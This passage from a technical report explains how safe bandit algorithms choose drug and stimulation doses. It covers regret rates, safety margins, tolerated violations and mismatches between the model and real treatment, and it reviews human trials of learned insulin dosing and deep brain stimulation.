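That agreement depends heavily on the weight $w$. The average scores in the replay were 0.31 for benefit and −0.11 for safety at the middle dose, 0.44 and −0.30 at the highest dose, and −0.52 and 0.46 for placebo. The middle dose therefore has the highest combined score only if $w$ is between about 0.41 and 0.59. Above that range the highest dose scores highest, and below it placebo does. Few doctors could say with confidence whether their own weight is 0.55 or 0.65, yet that difference changes which dose scores highest.

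A weight also has the same weakness as the low-blood-sugar penalty described earlier, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Weighting seems defensible when earlier trials have ruled out the dangerous doses and the remaining side effects are mild or reversible. For a severe reaction, a trial needs a limit as well as a weight.

### Why safe sets and statistical inference conflict

A trial's results also have to convince people who don't trust its model. Kanrar and colleagues therefore estimate how well each dose works with a method that stays valid even if their model of the patients is wrong. The method reweights outcomes by the probability of the treatment, as Jagerman and colleagues do with old records.

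This requires

$$\Pr(\text{dose } d \mid x_n, \text{earlier data}) > 0$$

for every dose, every participant and every round. A safe set violates the condition on purpose. It gives a dose outside the set a probability of zero, which reweighting can't correct.

The condition also has to hold by a comfortable margin. Kanrar and colleagues kept the probability of choosing each option above a minimum and tested several values for that minimum. Their confidence interval for each dose should have missed the true effect at some point in about 1.7% of trials. The table gives the actual share of trials in which the middle dose's interval missed, in the setting with the larger differences between doses.

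| Minimum probability of each option | Weighted sampler | Benefit-only sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 65% |
| 1% | 17% | 49% |
| 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

The recommended minimum probability of assigning a participant to each dose is 5% or 10%. The alopecia replay used 5%, so on average at least 40 of the 654 participants got the highest dose regardless of the safety results, including ten in the random opening phase. The minimum keeps the statistical inference valid by continuing to give some people a dose despite existing evidence against it.

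SAFE-T can estimate the toxicity of a dose that a group has never taken, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how the dose-toxicity curve continues. Kanrar and colleagues set out to avoid relying on such assumptions. Researchers who want a dose-finding trial to be safe and to support robust inference have to give up some of the questions they could study.

One approach is to run an escalation trial to find the range of tolerable doses, then a phase IIb trial that randomises participants to doses within that range.

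The split works less well when patients differ, because the condition applies to each participant's context. Suppose a drug's highest dose is tolerable for most people but dangerous for those with impaired kidneys. To estimate the dose's average effect on everyone, the trial would have to keep giving it to some patients with impaired kidneys. If the trial withholds the dose from them and randomises the rest, it can still estimate the effect in people with healthy kidneys, but any estimate for those with impaired kidneys has to come from a model.

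## What the restriction costs in learning speed

Some of the doses that a safe learner withholds are in fact safe and would work better than the ones patients get. Certifying better doses takes time, so patients get them later. If no chain of certifiable doses leads to the best one, patients never get it. Some safety rules also keep every dose a certain distance below the true limit, however much data arrive, so patients lose some benefit even after learning ends.

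### How fast regret grows

Researchers usually measure the delay by how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, $N$. The average shortfall per patient stays constant if regret grows in proportion to $N$, and shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly. With an ordinary linear UCB rule and no safety limit, regret grows about as fast as $\sqrt{N}$.

Amani and colleagues prove that Safe-LUCB matches this rate if the best allowed dose lies below the limit by a known gap. If the gap is zero or unknown, their bound grows as $N^{2/3}$. The table compares the two rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

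| Rounds | $\sqrt{N}$ | $N^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

At the square-root rate, the average shortfall falls to 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. At the slower rate this takes a million.

The slower rate results from a compromise over the length of the random opening phase. Suppose each random round costs one unit of regret. After $B$ such rounds, the learner's idea of where the limit lies is still off by about $1/\sqrt{B}$. A best dose that sits exactly at the limit therefore stays outside the safe set, and each later patient loses about $1/\sqrt{B}$. The total is roughly

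$$B + \frac{N}{\sqrt{B}}$$

For 10,000 rounds, a random phase of 100 rounds gives a total of 1,100, and one of 2,500 rounds gives 2,700. A phase of about 300 rounds gives the lowest total, about 880. The best phase length and the resulting total both grow as $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of rounds. If the gap is positive, the best dose enters the safe set as soon as the error is smaller than the gap, so the random phase needs to grow only with the logarithm of $N$.

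### Scaling back towards a safe dose

Later algorithms again achieve regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, even when the best dose lies at the limit. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) presents one, LC-LUCB, which has no random phase. It measures toxicity directly and starts from a known safe dose whose toxicity $h_0$ is strictly below the limit $L$.

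Their proof considers a mixture of the safe dose and the best one. If $\bar h$ is the highest toxicity that the data still allow for the best dose, the learner can already certify a mixture in which the best dose has the share

$$\gamma = \frac{L - h_0}{\bar h - h_0}$$

Suppose the safe dose causes toxic reactions in 10% of patients, the limit is 30%, and the best dose could cause them in up to 50%. The learner can move halfway from the safe dose to the best one. Once the data lower that upper estimate to 35%, it can move 80% of the way. The remaining loss shrinks as the uncertainty does, so the learner doesn't have to stop and explore at random.

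LC-LUCB picks the permitted dose with the highest plausible benefit, and it widens the benefit intervals to encourage exploration near the limit. If the safe dose has a benefit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lies 0.2 below the toxicity limit, the intervals must be six times their normal width. Some permitted dose then always looks at least as good as the best dose really is. With $k$ weights to estimate and a safe dose whose benefit is $v_0$, regret grows no faster than

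$$\left(1 + \frac{1 - v_0}{L - h_0}\right) k \sqrt{N}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The fraction compares what the learner could gain over the safe dose with the room it has to explore. A forerunner of this work, *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), already warns that a safe action close to the limit makes learning hard.

The result requires every dose between the safe one and any other to be available. It also doesn't fully answer whether $N^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate in Amani and colleagues' setting, which they left open. Safe-LUCB never observes toxicity, and Pacchiano and colleagues note that their own rate carries over only in special cases. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) obtains a square-root rate for more general prediction models, with a fixed number of actions and a positive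 safety gap.

Algorithms whose regret grows at the same rate can still learn at very different speeds. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove a regret bound that also grows as $\sqrt{N}$ but includes the factor $1 + c_{\max}/L$, where $c_{\max}$ is the worst-case toxicity of the full dose. If $c_{\max}$ is 1, tightening the limit $L$ from 1 to 0.1 raises this factor from 2 to 11. The learner would then need about 30 times as many patients to guarantee the same average shortfall. These figures come from an upper bound, so the true slowdown may be smaller.

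Demirel and colleagues prove that ESCADA's safety rule adds at most a constant to the regret bound, however long the run. The proof covers a patient who always eats the same meal. They say a similar result for varying meals would need further assumptions about how regularly each kind of meal comes up. In their simulation with mixed meals, the versions without the safety rule had lower regret, but the difference in average glucose was small, at 114 mg/dl without the rule and 117 with it, against a target of 112.5.

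### Doses the learner can never reach

ESCADA's proof also requires at least one dose in the initial safe set to be connected to the ideal dose through doses that all keep the expected outcome inside both limits, with a small margin. If a dose in between is unsafe, the learner can't reach the doses beyond it, even if they are safe.

This condition is easy to meet for a single drug whose effect always changes in the same direction as the dose rises. If 4 units of insulin bring a patient's average glucose to 150 mg/dl and 6.5 units bring it to the target, every dose in between gives a value between the two. Gaps are more likely when a treatment combines two drugs, or when a drug's effect reverses at higher doses.

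Even when there is a safe path to a better dose, the learner can't follow it if the dose can't be changed in small enough steps. Suppose a patient's usual dose gives an average glucose of 170 mg/dl, the upper limit is 180, and the learner assumes that half a unit could change the average by up to 12.5 mg/dl in either direction. Under that assumption, the next half unit could bring the average to 182.5, so the learner can't try it. If the pen delivers only half units, the patient stays at 170 permanently, and each breakfast adds 57.5 mg/dl to the regret, or 5,750 over 100 breakfasts. More readings don't help, because the step would be ruled out even if the current average were known exactly. If the model also included the fact that insulin never raises glucose, the learner could increase the dose at once.

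The restriction slows learning most when the learner treats doses as unrelated categories. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that taking the safe action then reveals nothing about the others, so no algorithm can certify another action as safe without trying it. A warfarin bandit with separate tallies for low, medium and high doses would have to give every patient the starting level forever. In theory, the learner could try the other levels under a limit on the average toxicity of a random assignment, but that wouldn't protect the patients who are assigned a dangerous dose.

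### The margin that stays

Even a learner that knows a patient's average toxicity exactly may have to keep the dose well below the limit. The realised-outcome constraint of Dragazis and Pacchiano has this effect. In the earlier example with a toxicity limit of 0.5, an average toxicity of 0.4 at the full dose and a variation of 0.2, a tolerated risk of 1% permits only

$$\frac{0.5}{0.4 + 0.2 \times 3.03} \approx 50\%$$

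of the full dose. If benefit is proportional to the effect, the patient gets half the benefit that a limit on average toxicity would allow. If the designer knew that the variation was normal, the patient could have 58% of the full dose.

Regret excludes the standing margin because it is measured against the best dose under the same constraint. Lowering the tolerated risk from 1% to 0.01% would cut this patient's dose from 50% to 40% but leave the regret bound unchanged. A hospital comparing algorithms should therefore also look at how much patients benefit.

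Other methods keep a margin to make the learning itself safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that keeps every policy it tries at least a fixed distance inside the constraints throughout the run. Such a margin is the biggest disadvantage when the best dose is right at a toxicity limit.

### Why some delay is unavoidable

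A better algorithm can't remove all of the delay. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove a lower bound for any learner that must be safe in every round with high probability. Write $m_0$ for the margin by which its starting policy meets the constraint, and $m_{\max}$ for the widest margin that any policy could have. On some problems, regret is then at least of the order of

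$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{m_{\max}} + \frac{1}{m_0\, m_{\max}}$$

The second term measures the delay at the start. In a rough medical version of the argument, usual care is only just within the toxicity limit. Two new treatments both work better, but one is comfortably within the limit and the other is above it, and nobody knows which is which. The learner may assign treatments at random as long as the average toxicity of the assignment stays within the limit.

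To be safe whichever treatment is toxic, the learner can give the new treatments to only about $m_0/m_{\max}$ of patients. With $m_0 = 0.02$ and $m_{\max} = 0.1$, that is one patient in five. The two treatments differ only modestly in toxicity, so each result carries little information, about $m_{\max}^2 = 0.01$ on the scale used in the proof. The average patient contributes 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the learner needs around 500 patients to find out which treatment is safe, and most of them get the inferior usual care. Halving the starting margin doubles the number to 1,000.

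The first term comes from a treatment that may be exactly at the limit or very slightly above it. An excess this small cannot be detected in $N$ rounds, so a safe learner has to keep using a less effective treatment part of the time in case the first treatment is over the limit. After 10,000 rounds with $m_{\max} = 0.1$, this adds about 1,000 units of regret, ignoring constants.

In this model, the benefits may change arbitrarily from round to round, and the limit applies to the average toxicity of a random assignment rather than to each patient's dose. A learner that never gives an unsafe dose also meets this weaker limit, so the lower bound applies to it too.

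Zuo and Stradi also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It first looks for a policy whose margin is at least half the widest possible, then uses that policy as its new fallback, so the narrow starting margin slows only the first search. For an earlier method that keeps its original fallback, they prove a bound of order $\sqrt{N}/m_0$, which is 5,000 in the example after 10,000 rounds. The new algorithm's bound is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. In a clinic, this would mean looking first for a treatment with a wide safety margin, and only then for the most effective one.

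*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that falls back on a known safe policy whenever its estimate of that policy's safety is uncertain by more than half the margin $m_0$, the gap between the policy's rate of harm and the limit. The number of such rounds is at most proportional to $1/m_0^2$. Suppose the safe policy is the usual dose, which causes toxic reactions in 20% of patients, and the limit is 30%. Estimating that rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes 246 patients. If the limit is 25%, the estimate must be within 2.5 points, which takes 983.

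The quality of the fallback also matters. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proves a lower bound on regret in which the safety term is proportional to the difference in performance between the safe strategy and the best one. If usual care is already nearly as good as the best allowed treatment, safety adds almost no regret. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) prove in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* that knowing the starting margin exactly doesn't remove the delay, even for learners that get their feedback from a quantum computer.

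### Allowing small violations

A learner that may exceed the limit slightly doesn't need a safe starting dose and isn't held back by a narrow margin. Gangrade and Saligrama compare both approaches. Their strict algorithm, S-COLTS, never breaks the constraints with high probability, but its regret bound includes the factor

$$1 + \frac{\Delta}{\Gamma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra benefit of the best dose over the safe one and $\Gamma$ is the safe dose's margin. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\Gamma = 0.02$, the factor is 26. Their tolerant algorithm, R-COLTS, draws several random models in each round and follows the one that promises the most benefit. Its bound has no such factor, but the total violation can grow as $\sqrt{N}$. Safe rounds don't offset unsafe ones in this total.

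If the constraint limits the probability of a toxic reaction, the total violation is the number of extra reactions expected from doses above the limit, compared with doses exactly at the limit. This total could be 10 over 100 patients and 100 over 10,000 patients, which is fewer extra reactions per patient but more overall. These figures ignore constants, which could make them much larger.

Uncertainty remains even when violations are allowed. Gangrade and Saligrama list a lower bound under which regret and total violation can't both grow more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$. When the best dose lies at an unknown limit, a strict learner's errors are underdoses, and allowing violations turns some of them into overdoses.

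There is a reasonable case for tolerating some breaches of a toxicity limit in some areas of medicine. With a limit of 30%, a dose that causes reactions in 31% of patients is hardly worse than one that causes them in 29%. Cancer trials already accept a sizeable chance that a dose is too toxic. If the reaction is mild, reversible and closely monitored, the benefit patients lose under a strict rule may outweigh the harm it prevents.

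The main objection is that a bound on the total doesn't limit the harm to any one patient. A total of 10 could mean 100 patients whose risk is 10 percentage points above the limit, or 20 whose risk is 50 points above it. The largest violations are also likely to come early, while the estimates are poor. Such a bound is unacceptable for severe hypoglycaemia or a brain haemorrhage, where a single large error can kill. A dosing system could use a strict limit for severe harms and one that allows some violations for mild side effects, though the strict limit would still delay learning.

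### What shortens the delay

Prior data help most when they concern the fallback dose. LC-LUCB assumes that this dose's benefit and toxicity are known. If they aren't, Pacchiano and colleagues have it give only the fallback dose until it has estimated them. In the example with 246 patients, reliable records on 200 similar patients would reduce the number still needed to 46. Records distorted by confounding would also reduce that number, but the learner might then start from a wrong estimate.

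Knowing the direction of a drug's effect can save even more time. In the earlier insulin example, it cut the number of measurements from three to one, and it means the patient who was stuck at 170 mg/dl is no longer stuck. Assuming a known dose-response curve, as Dragazis and Pacchiano do, saves more time but is riskier, because the shape of the curve is harder to know than its direction.

The third option is to share information. In the simulator, ESCADA expanded its safe sets faster when it could use results from the same patient's other meals. Sharing results between patients is riskier because they may respond differently.

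Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 25 mg/dl in the average patient, with a standard deviation of 10 between patients. Data from thousands of other patients can be used to estimate the average precisely, but a new patient's figure could still be 45. A learner that used the average for everyone might give a patient at 130 mg/dl two extra units to bring glucose down to 80. If that patient's glucose fell by 45 per unit, it would drop to 40 instead.

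A better model would estimate the differences between patients as well as the average. The designer could then plan for a fall of 45 mg/dl per unit and allow this patient (130 − 70)/45, or 1.3 extra units. Without shared data, the designer might have to assume a worst case of 80 mg/dl per unit and allow only 0.75 units. Sharing data therefore speeds up the first steps. If sensitivity is normally distributed, about 2% of patients would still be more sensitive than the model allows for, and only their own readings can reveal this.

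### Why growth rates say little about 50 patients

Growth rates describe how regret increases as the number of rounds becomes very large. In a small trial, the constants they leave out can matter more. Suppose one algorithm's regret is $5\sqrt{N}$ and another's is $2N^{2/3}$. After 50 patients, the first has a regret of 35 and the second only 27. The first algorithm has the better growth rate, but its regret is lower only after about 244 patients.

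The guarantees can also be too loose to be useful for a trial this small. With five weights, 50 patients, and a safe dose that has a benefit of 0.5 and a toxicity 0.2 below the limit, the LC-LUCB regret bound is 3.5 × 5 × √50, or about 124, even without its constants and logarithms. Regret can't exceed 50 in this trial, because no patient can lose more than the maximum benefit of 1. Giving everyone the safe dose would limit it to 25. ESCADA's added constant is also loose, because the proof assumes the worst possible outcome in every round of the expansion phase.

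For a trial of 50 people, simulations of trials that size are more useful than a theoretical growth rate. The theory still helps in choosing what to vary in the simulations, above all the starting margin, the quality of the fallback and the distance to the best dose. In the example from Zuo and Stradi, the margins were narrow and the learner needed around 500 patients. With margins that narrow, a trial of 50 could easily end before the learner identifies the better treatment.

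### Overdose against undertreatment

Slow learning harms patients by prolonging undertreatment. Suppose a low dose helps 30% of patients and causes toxic reactions in 10%, while a higher dose helps 60% and causes reactions in 30%, which is just within the safety limit. If the learner gives 200 patients the low dose before it certifies the higher one, 60 fewer benefit and 40 fewer have a reaction than if they had received the higher dose. The delay is justified only if a reaction is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed benefit.

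That calculation uses hindsight. At the start, the higher dose might be equally likely to have a reaction rate of 30% or 60%. Giving it to 100 patients would then help 30 more of them but cause an expected 35 extra reactions, so waiting is worthwhile even if a reaction is slightly less bad than a missed benefit. As the data rule out the 60% rate, the case for waiting weakens. A fixed level of caution can therefore be right for the first patients and too strict for later ones.

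The harm from undertreatment depends on the disease. For mealtime insulin, a few weeks of moderately high glucose usually do less damage than one episode of severe low glucose, which favours small dose increases. Small increases are harder to justify if they leave glucose high for months. With warfarin, too low a dose can lead to a stroke as irreversible as a major bleed, so an error in either direction can cause serious harm. A patient with an aggressive cancer may not live long enough to benefit if the system takes a year to certify a higher dose as safe.

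It also matters which patients get less suitable doses while the system learns. A patient whose own insulin needs are being learned gets cautious doses early on and better ones later, but when the system learns a starting dose from a series of new patients, the delay harms the first patients and only later ones benefit. Total regret adds these losses together, so it doesn't show whether they fell on a few patients.

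A safety limit on the dose doesn't prevent long undertreatment, so a dosing system needs a separate rule for that. For example, if a patient's INR is still below 2 after a set number of visits, the system could hand the decision to a doctor. The doctor could raise the dose and test the INR more often, which would give the learner the data it lacked.

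## From simulation to patients

A doctor who takes over from the learner can ask what the patient took yesterday, how they feel and whether they skipped a tablet. The bandit model leaves out most of this information. It assumes that each dose acts once, that the outcome arrives before the next decision, and that a dose will have the same average effect next month as it has today. Treatment violates these assumptions to varying degrees, and when it does, a certified dose can do harm.

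### Where treatment departs from the model

#### Earlier doses that are still acting

In the linear-model example, a breakfast dose of 5.5 units had a certified range of 96 to 124 mg/dl for average glucose, and each extra unit lowered glucose by 40 mg/dl. The readings behind that range all came from mornings with no other mealtime insulin in the body. One morning the patient wakes with high glucose, injects 3 units to correct it and eats breakfast two hours later. Glucose is back to its usual level by then, so the context looks the same as on any other day. But if insulin acts evenly over four hours, 1.5 of the 3 units have yet to act and will lower glucose by another 60 mg/dl.

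| Breakfast dose (units) | Insulin still active (units) | Range for average glucose (mg/dl) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0 | 96–124 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 36–64 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 96–124 |

With the usual 5.5 units, the whole range is now below the limit of 70. The learner estimated the dose's effect correctly, but the patient effectively had 7 units.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the active insulin from the new dose, as in the last row, and many insulin pumps do this. The pump needs an estimate of how long insulin acts. If it acts for five hours in this patient, 1.8 units remain instead of 1.5, and glucose ends up 12 mg/dl lower than planned. A designer can instead add the active insulin to the context and let the learner estimate its effect. The learner would have no data on such mornings at first, so it would need an initial safe set for them.

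A glucose reading 2.5 hours after a meal similarly misses part of the dose's effect, because more than a third of it is still to come. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle avoided this by using the lowest glucose level in the hours after the post-meal peak.

Warfarin builds up over a longer period. Its half-life is 40 hours, so a patient taking one tablet a day ends up with about 2.9 tablets' worth in the body, and the first INR reading reflects only about a third of that amount. Waiting eight days lets the drug get close to its final level, so a reading taken then is a much better guide to the dose's effect.

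#### Toxicity that appears weeks later

A cancer drug might cause serious reactions in 40% of patients, half of them in the first four weeks and half between weeks 5 and 12. A trial that counts reactions for only four weeks would measure a rate of 20%, and the dose would pass a limit of 30%. Following every cohort for 12 weeks would reveal the true rate, but ten cohorts would then take 120 weeks instead of 40.

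The time-to-event version of continual reassessment, which Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell introduced in 2000, weights patients by how much of their follow-up they have completed. If six patients have gone the full 12 weeks without a reaction and another six have gone six weeks, they count as roughly nine patients. This gives the second group too much weight if the harm starts late, because six weeks without a reaction are no evidence about one that begins in week 8.

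A learning system can also limit how many patients have received an unfamiliar dose and do not yet have a known outcome. This is a looser version of the EMA's advice to dose one person first.

#### Facts that nobody recorded

A patient exercises before breakfast one day in five and doesn't tell the system. The same dose gives an average glucose of 120 mg/dl on rest days and 60 on exercise days. The overall average is 108, which is almost ideal, yet the patient has hypoglycaemia on one morning in five.

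*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes unrecorded traits that stay fairly constant from influences that come and go, such as stress. A separate model for each patient accounts for the effect of an unrecorded gene, which is always present, but not for that of exercise, which varies from day to day. A realised-outcome constraint would reject the dose in the example but also force a lower dose on the four mornings in five when the usual one is fine. Asking about exercise is better if the patient will answer.

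#### Doses not taken as recommended

Suppose the learner recommends 7 mg of warfarin a day and the patient forgets two tablets a week. The patient takes an average of 5 mg a day, the INR is 2.5, and the learner classifies 7 mg as safe. Then the patient goes into hospital, where nurses give every tablet, and the average dose taken rises by 40% although the prescription hasn't changed.

The system can learn from the dose the patient takes, recorded by a connected insulin pen or a count of the remaining tablets, rather than the dose it recommended, but this reintroduces confounding. Patients who skip tablets because they have noticed bruises will make low doses look more dangerous than they are. Whichever dose the system learns from, the safety check should assume that the patient takes the full recommended dose, because they might do so at any time.

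#### A response that changes

Patients need different doses when they lose weight, recover from infections or develop kidney disease. Safe-set algorithms handle these changes badly. In the version of StageOpt that Sui and colleagues analyse, confidence intervals can only narrow and the safe set can only grow, so a dose that enters it never leaves.

A learner that revises its estimates can still be slow to detect a change in a patient's response. After 40 readings with an average of 110 mg/dl, the response shifts and the same dose now gives 60. Ten readings later, the overall average is still 100, and the dose looks safe. Using only the last ten readings would give an average of 60, but the interval would be more than twice as wide as with all 50, and the learner would have to stop recommending doses at the edge of the safe set.

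*From dawn till dusk* (Fleming, Pont Sanchis and colleagues, 2023) adds time to the model so that it can track the best setting of a nerve stimulator as that setting shifts with the progress of a disease or with biological rhythms. A predictable rhythm is easier to track because data from last week's mornings help predict the best setting for tomorrow morning. A sudden illness has no such pattern, so the system has to detect it or someone has to report it.

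Another problem is badly chosen smoothness settings, which have led to safety violations elsewhere, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026).

### Has a bandit treated patients yet?

In 2015 Sofía Villar, Jack Bowden and James Wason wrote that the bandit model had "yet to be applied to an actual clinical trial", which Khezeli and Bitar quote as a reason to develop safe algorithms. In their 2013 abstract, *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason gave loss of statistical power as a major reason the model had not been used. If 100 patients are split evenly between two treatments that each work about half the time, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points. If a bandit algorithm sends 90 of them to one treatment, the standard error rises to nearly 17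 points.

Bandits also met resistance from clinical researchers. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* includes a first-hand account by a statistician who had considered bandits ideal models for trials since a 1971 dissertation, but found that clinical researchers strongly disagreed.

The 2015 statement no longer holds. Trella and colleagues report that bandits and related algorithms have chosen messages for real people in studies of physical activity and weight loss. They designed their own contextual bandit for a trial of tooth-brushing messages, in which it decides twice a day whether to send one. These systems explore freely, which is easy to defend because an unhelpful message does little harm.

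Drug trials have used the idea too. *Machine learning applications in drug development* describes phase II designs based on Thompson sampling, including one for Alzheimer's disease. The phase II trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's antibody, assigned 856 people to five dosing schedules or placebo and adjusted the assignment probabilities as results came in. Partway through, a regulator had the trial stop giving the highest dose to carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling. In this report's terms, people removed the highest dose from the safe set for one context, patients who carry the variant.

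No published trial appears to have used a contextual bandit with a certified safe set to choose drug doses for patients. The closest precedent is escalation with overdose control, which doesn't try to maximise the benefit to participants. Papers on new methods still rely on hypothetical trials. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), for instance, explains its algorithm with an imagined test of a blood pressure drug.

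### Learned insulin doses in people

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known human test of learned insulin dosing, reported in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They used records of 12,981 hospital patients to train a model of how glucose responds to treatment. They then trained a dosing policy on patients simulated by that model, rewarding it for good glucose levels and penalising it for straying from the doctors' doses. The system explored in simulation, where a bad dose could not harm a real patient.

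The accuracy of the simulated patients therefore matters, and it was moderate. The model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dl for patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data and 41 mg/dl for others, a large error when the safe range is 70 to 180. The penalty for departing from doctors' doses probably did much to prevent unsafe recommendations.

The trial enrolled 16 inpatients with type 2 diabetes for up to five days. Their average glucose fell from about 200 mg/dl in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last, and time between 70 and 180 mg/dl rose from 61% to 86%. Time below 70 stayed at just over 1%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. A doctor reviewed the doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of the recommendations.

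The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, with standard meals and no scheduled exercise. These conditions also remove many of the problems caused by missing context and skipped doses.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomised 149 inpatients at three hospitals to five days of insulin doses chosen by either the same system or senior doctors. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the system to 8.0 points better, which excludes the 6-point deficit that the researchers had defined as unacceptable. Doctors set each patient's insulin on the first day and the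 system adjusted it from there, so a clinician's choice served as the safe starting point.

This is good evidence that the system doses hospital patients about as well as a senior specialist, but weaker evidence about rare harms, because the system group had at most 375 patient-days of treatment. If the system caused severe hypoglycaemia once in 1,000 patient-days, there would be a 69% chance of seeing no cases in that time. Neither trial report describes retraining the system on the trial's participants or choosing doses to gather information. Both trials tested a policy learned beforehand, although its recommendations changed with each patient's readings.

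Outside hospital, UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a 16-week trial with 30 participants who took insulin once a day. Each week, an algorithm used the previous two weeks of glucose sensor data to recommend a dose adjustment. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm, and from 50.2% to 55.3% in people who adjusted their insulin by checking their own glucose. The weekly interval is a sensible way to handle carry-over, because degludec, the insulin used, takes several days to build up. But the two groups differed in both the algorithm and the sensor, so the trial can't separate their effects. The algorithm adapts to the patient, but UVA Health mentions no deliberate exploration.

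A larger trial from 2020 involved 108 people aged 10 to 21 who used insulin pumps. For six months, half had their pump settings adjusted on advice from an automated system and half on advice from doctors. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that the system did no worse than the doctors. The same review notes that the algorithm's details are not fully public, so outsiders can't judge how it learns.

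Automated insulin delivery goes further, because a pump changes the dose every few minutes without anyone's approval. In 2022 the Bionic Pancreas Research Group reported a 13-week trial in 326 people with type 1 diabetes. Average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the past few months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. The device starts from the patient's weight alone and then adapts its dosing continually. It therefore learns on live patients, but it chooses doses only to control their glucose, not to gain information.

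*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, warns that the label "AI-assisted" covers very different methods. A good result for a self-adjusting pump is therefore weak evidence about an algorithm that experiments with mealtime doses. Evidence for such algorithms still comes mostly from simulations, as in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which used virtual adults and adolescents.

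### Safe exploration with nerve stimulation

Researchers have used safe-set algorithms to explore nerve stimulation settings in patients, where many effects appear quickly and fade soon after the setting changes. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (2022), Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues worked with 15 people with electrodes in the brain to treat tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, each patient rated side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and an algorithm chose the next setting.

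In the first phase, a clinician set the maximum voltage for each group of electrical contacts. In the second, which involved seven patients, a version of SafeOpt had to find the tolerable range by itself. It started at 1 volt and could never exceed 5. The researchers used the version without a steepness limit, which expands the safe set more aggressively, so they added a limit on each increase:

| Worst side effect so far | Largest increase, single contact | Largest increase, combined contacts |
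|---|---|---|
| None | 1 V | 1.5 V |
| Mild | 0.5 V | 0 V |
| Moderate or severe | 0 V | 0 V |

The algorithm followed the lower of this limit and its own safe set. The handwritten rule in the table was stricter than the safe set in an important respect, because it stopped all dose increases after a moderate side effect, while the statistical constraint excluded only severe ones.

The search ended after five settings in a row without a meaningful improvement, or after 30 settings at most. It took 17.7 settings on average, compared with 15.1 when a clinician had set the maximum. The final settings suppressed tremor about as well as the patients' existing ones. Three of the seven patients preferred the new setting, one preferred the old one, and three had no preference.

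*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested an algorithm that explores more aggressively on one paraplegic patient with electrodes on the spinal cord. The researchers began with 132 stimulation settings based on clinical knowledge and tried 504 more over a month. Control improved for seven of eight muscle groups. Three settings were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they did not cause pain or injury.

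Three in 504 is a low rate for an algorithm with such a weak guarantee. The algorithm allows a setting if the optimistic end of the confidence interval is safe, as SEEDA does with doses, and the proof covers this only when the required probability of safety is below 50%. The researchers had already narrowed the range of settings, which probably protected the patient more than the mathematics did. They warn that the algorithm could make more unsafe choices on an unfamiliar problem. In the StageOpt experiment, Sui and colleagues also varied the frequency and strength of the stimulation only within a narrow range.

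These studies show that a safe-set algorithm can explore on a person under supervision. Doses of most drugs are much harder to explore. Patients in the tremor study stopped their medication for at least 12 hours beforehand, waited ten minutes with the stimulator off, and then tried the settings in a single session. Testing seventeen warfarin doses for eight days each would take four and a half months, during which the patient's diet, health and other medicines could all change.

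### Safeguards around the learner

A safe set is only as reliable as the model and data used to compute it. The safeguards in these human studies depend less on that model and data, so they can catch errors that the safe set misses.

#### Hard caps

A cap is a maximum dose that no estimate can override. It is most useful against gross errors. If a patient types 600 g of carbohydrate instead of 60, a calculator with a ratio of 12 g per unit will suggest 50 units of insulin instead of 5. A safe set for a 600 g meal won't catch this error, but a cap of 10 units will limit the overdose. The cap won't affect smaller errors, such as typing 90 g instead of 60, which leads to a dose of 7.5 units.

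Caps also have to suit the patient. The policy that Wang and colleagues trained could choose doses from 1 to 40 units. Some people with type 2 diabetes need doses near the top of that range, but the same cap would be useless as a safeguard for a child.

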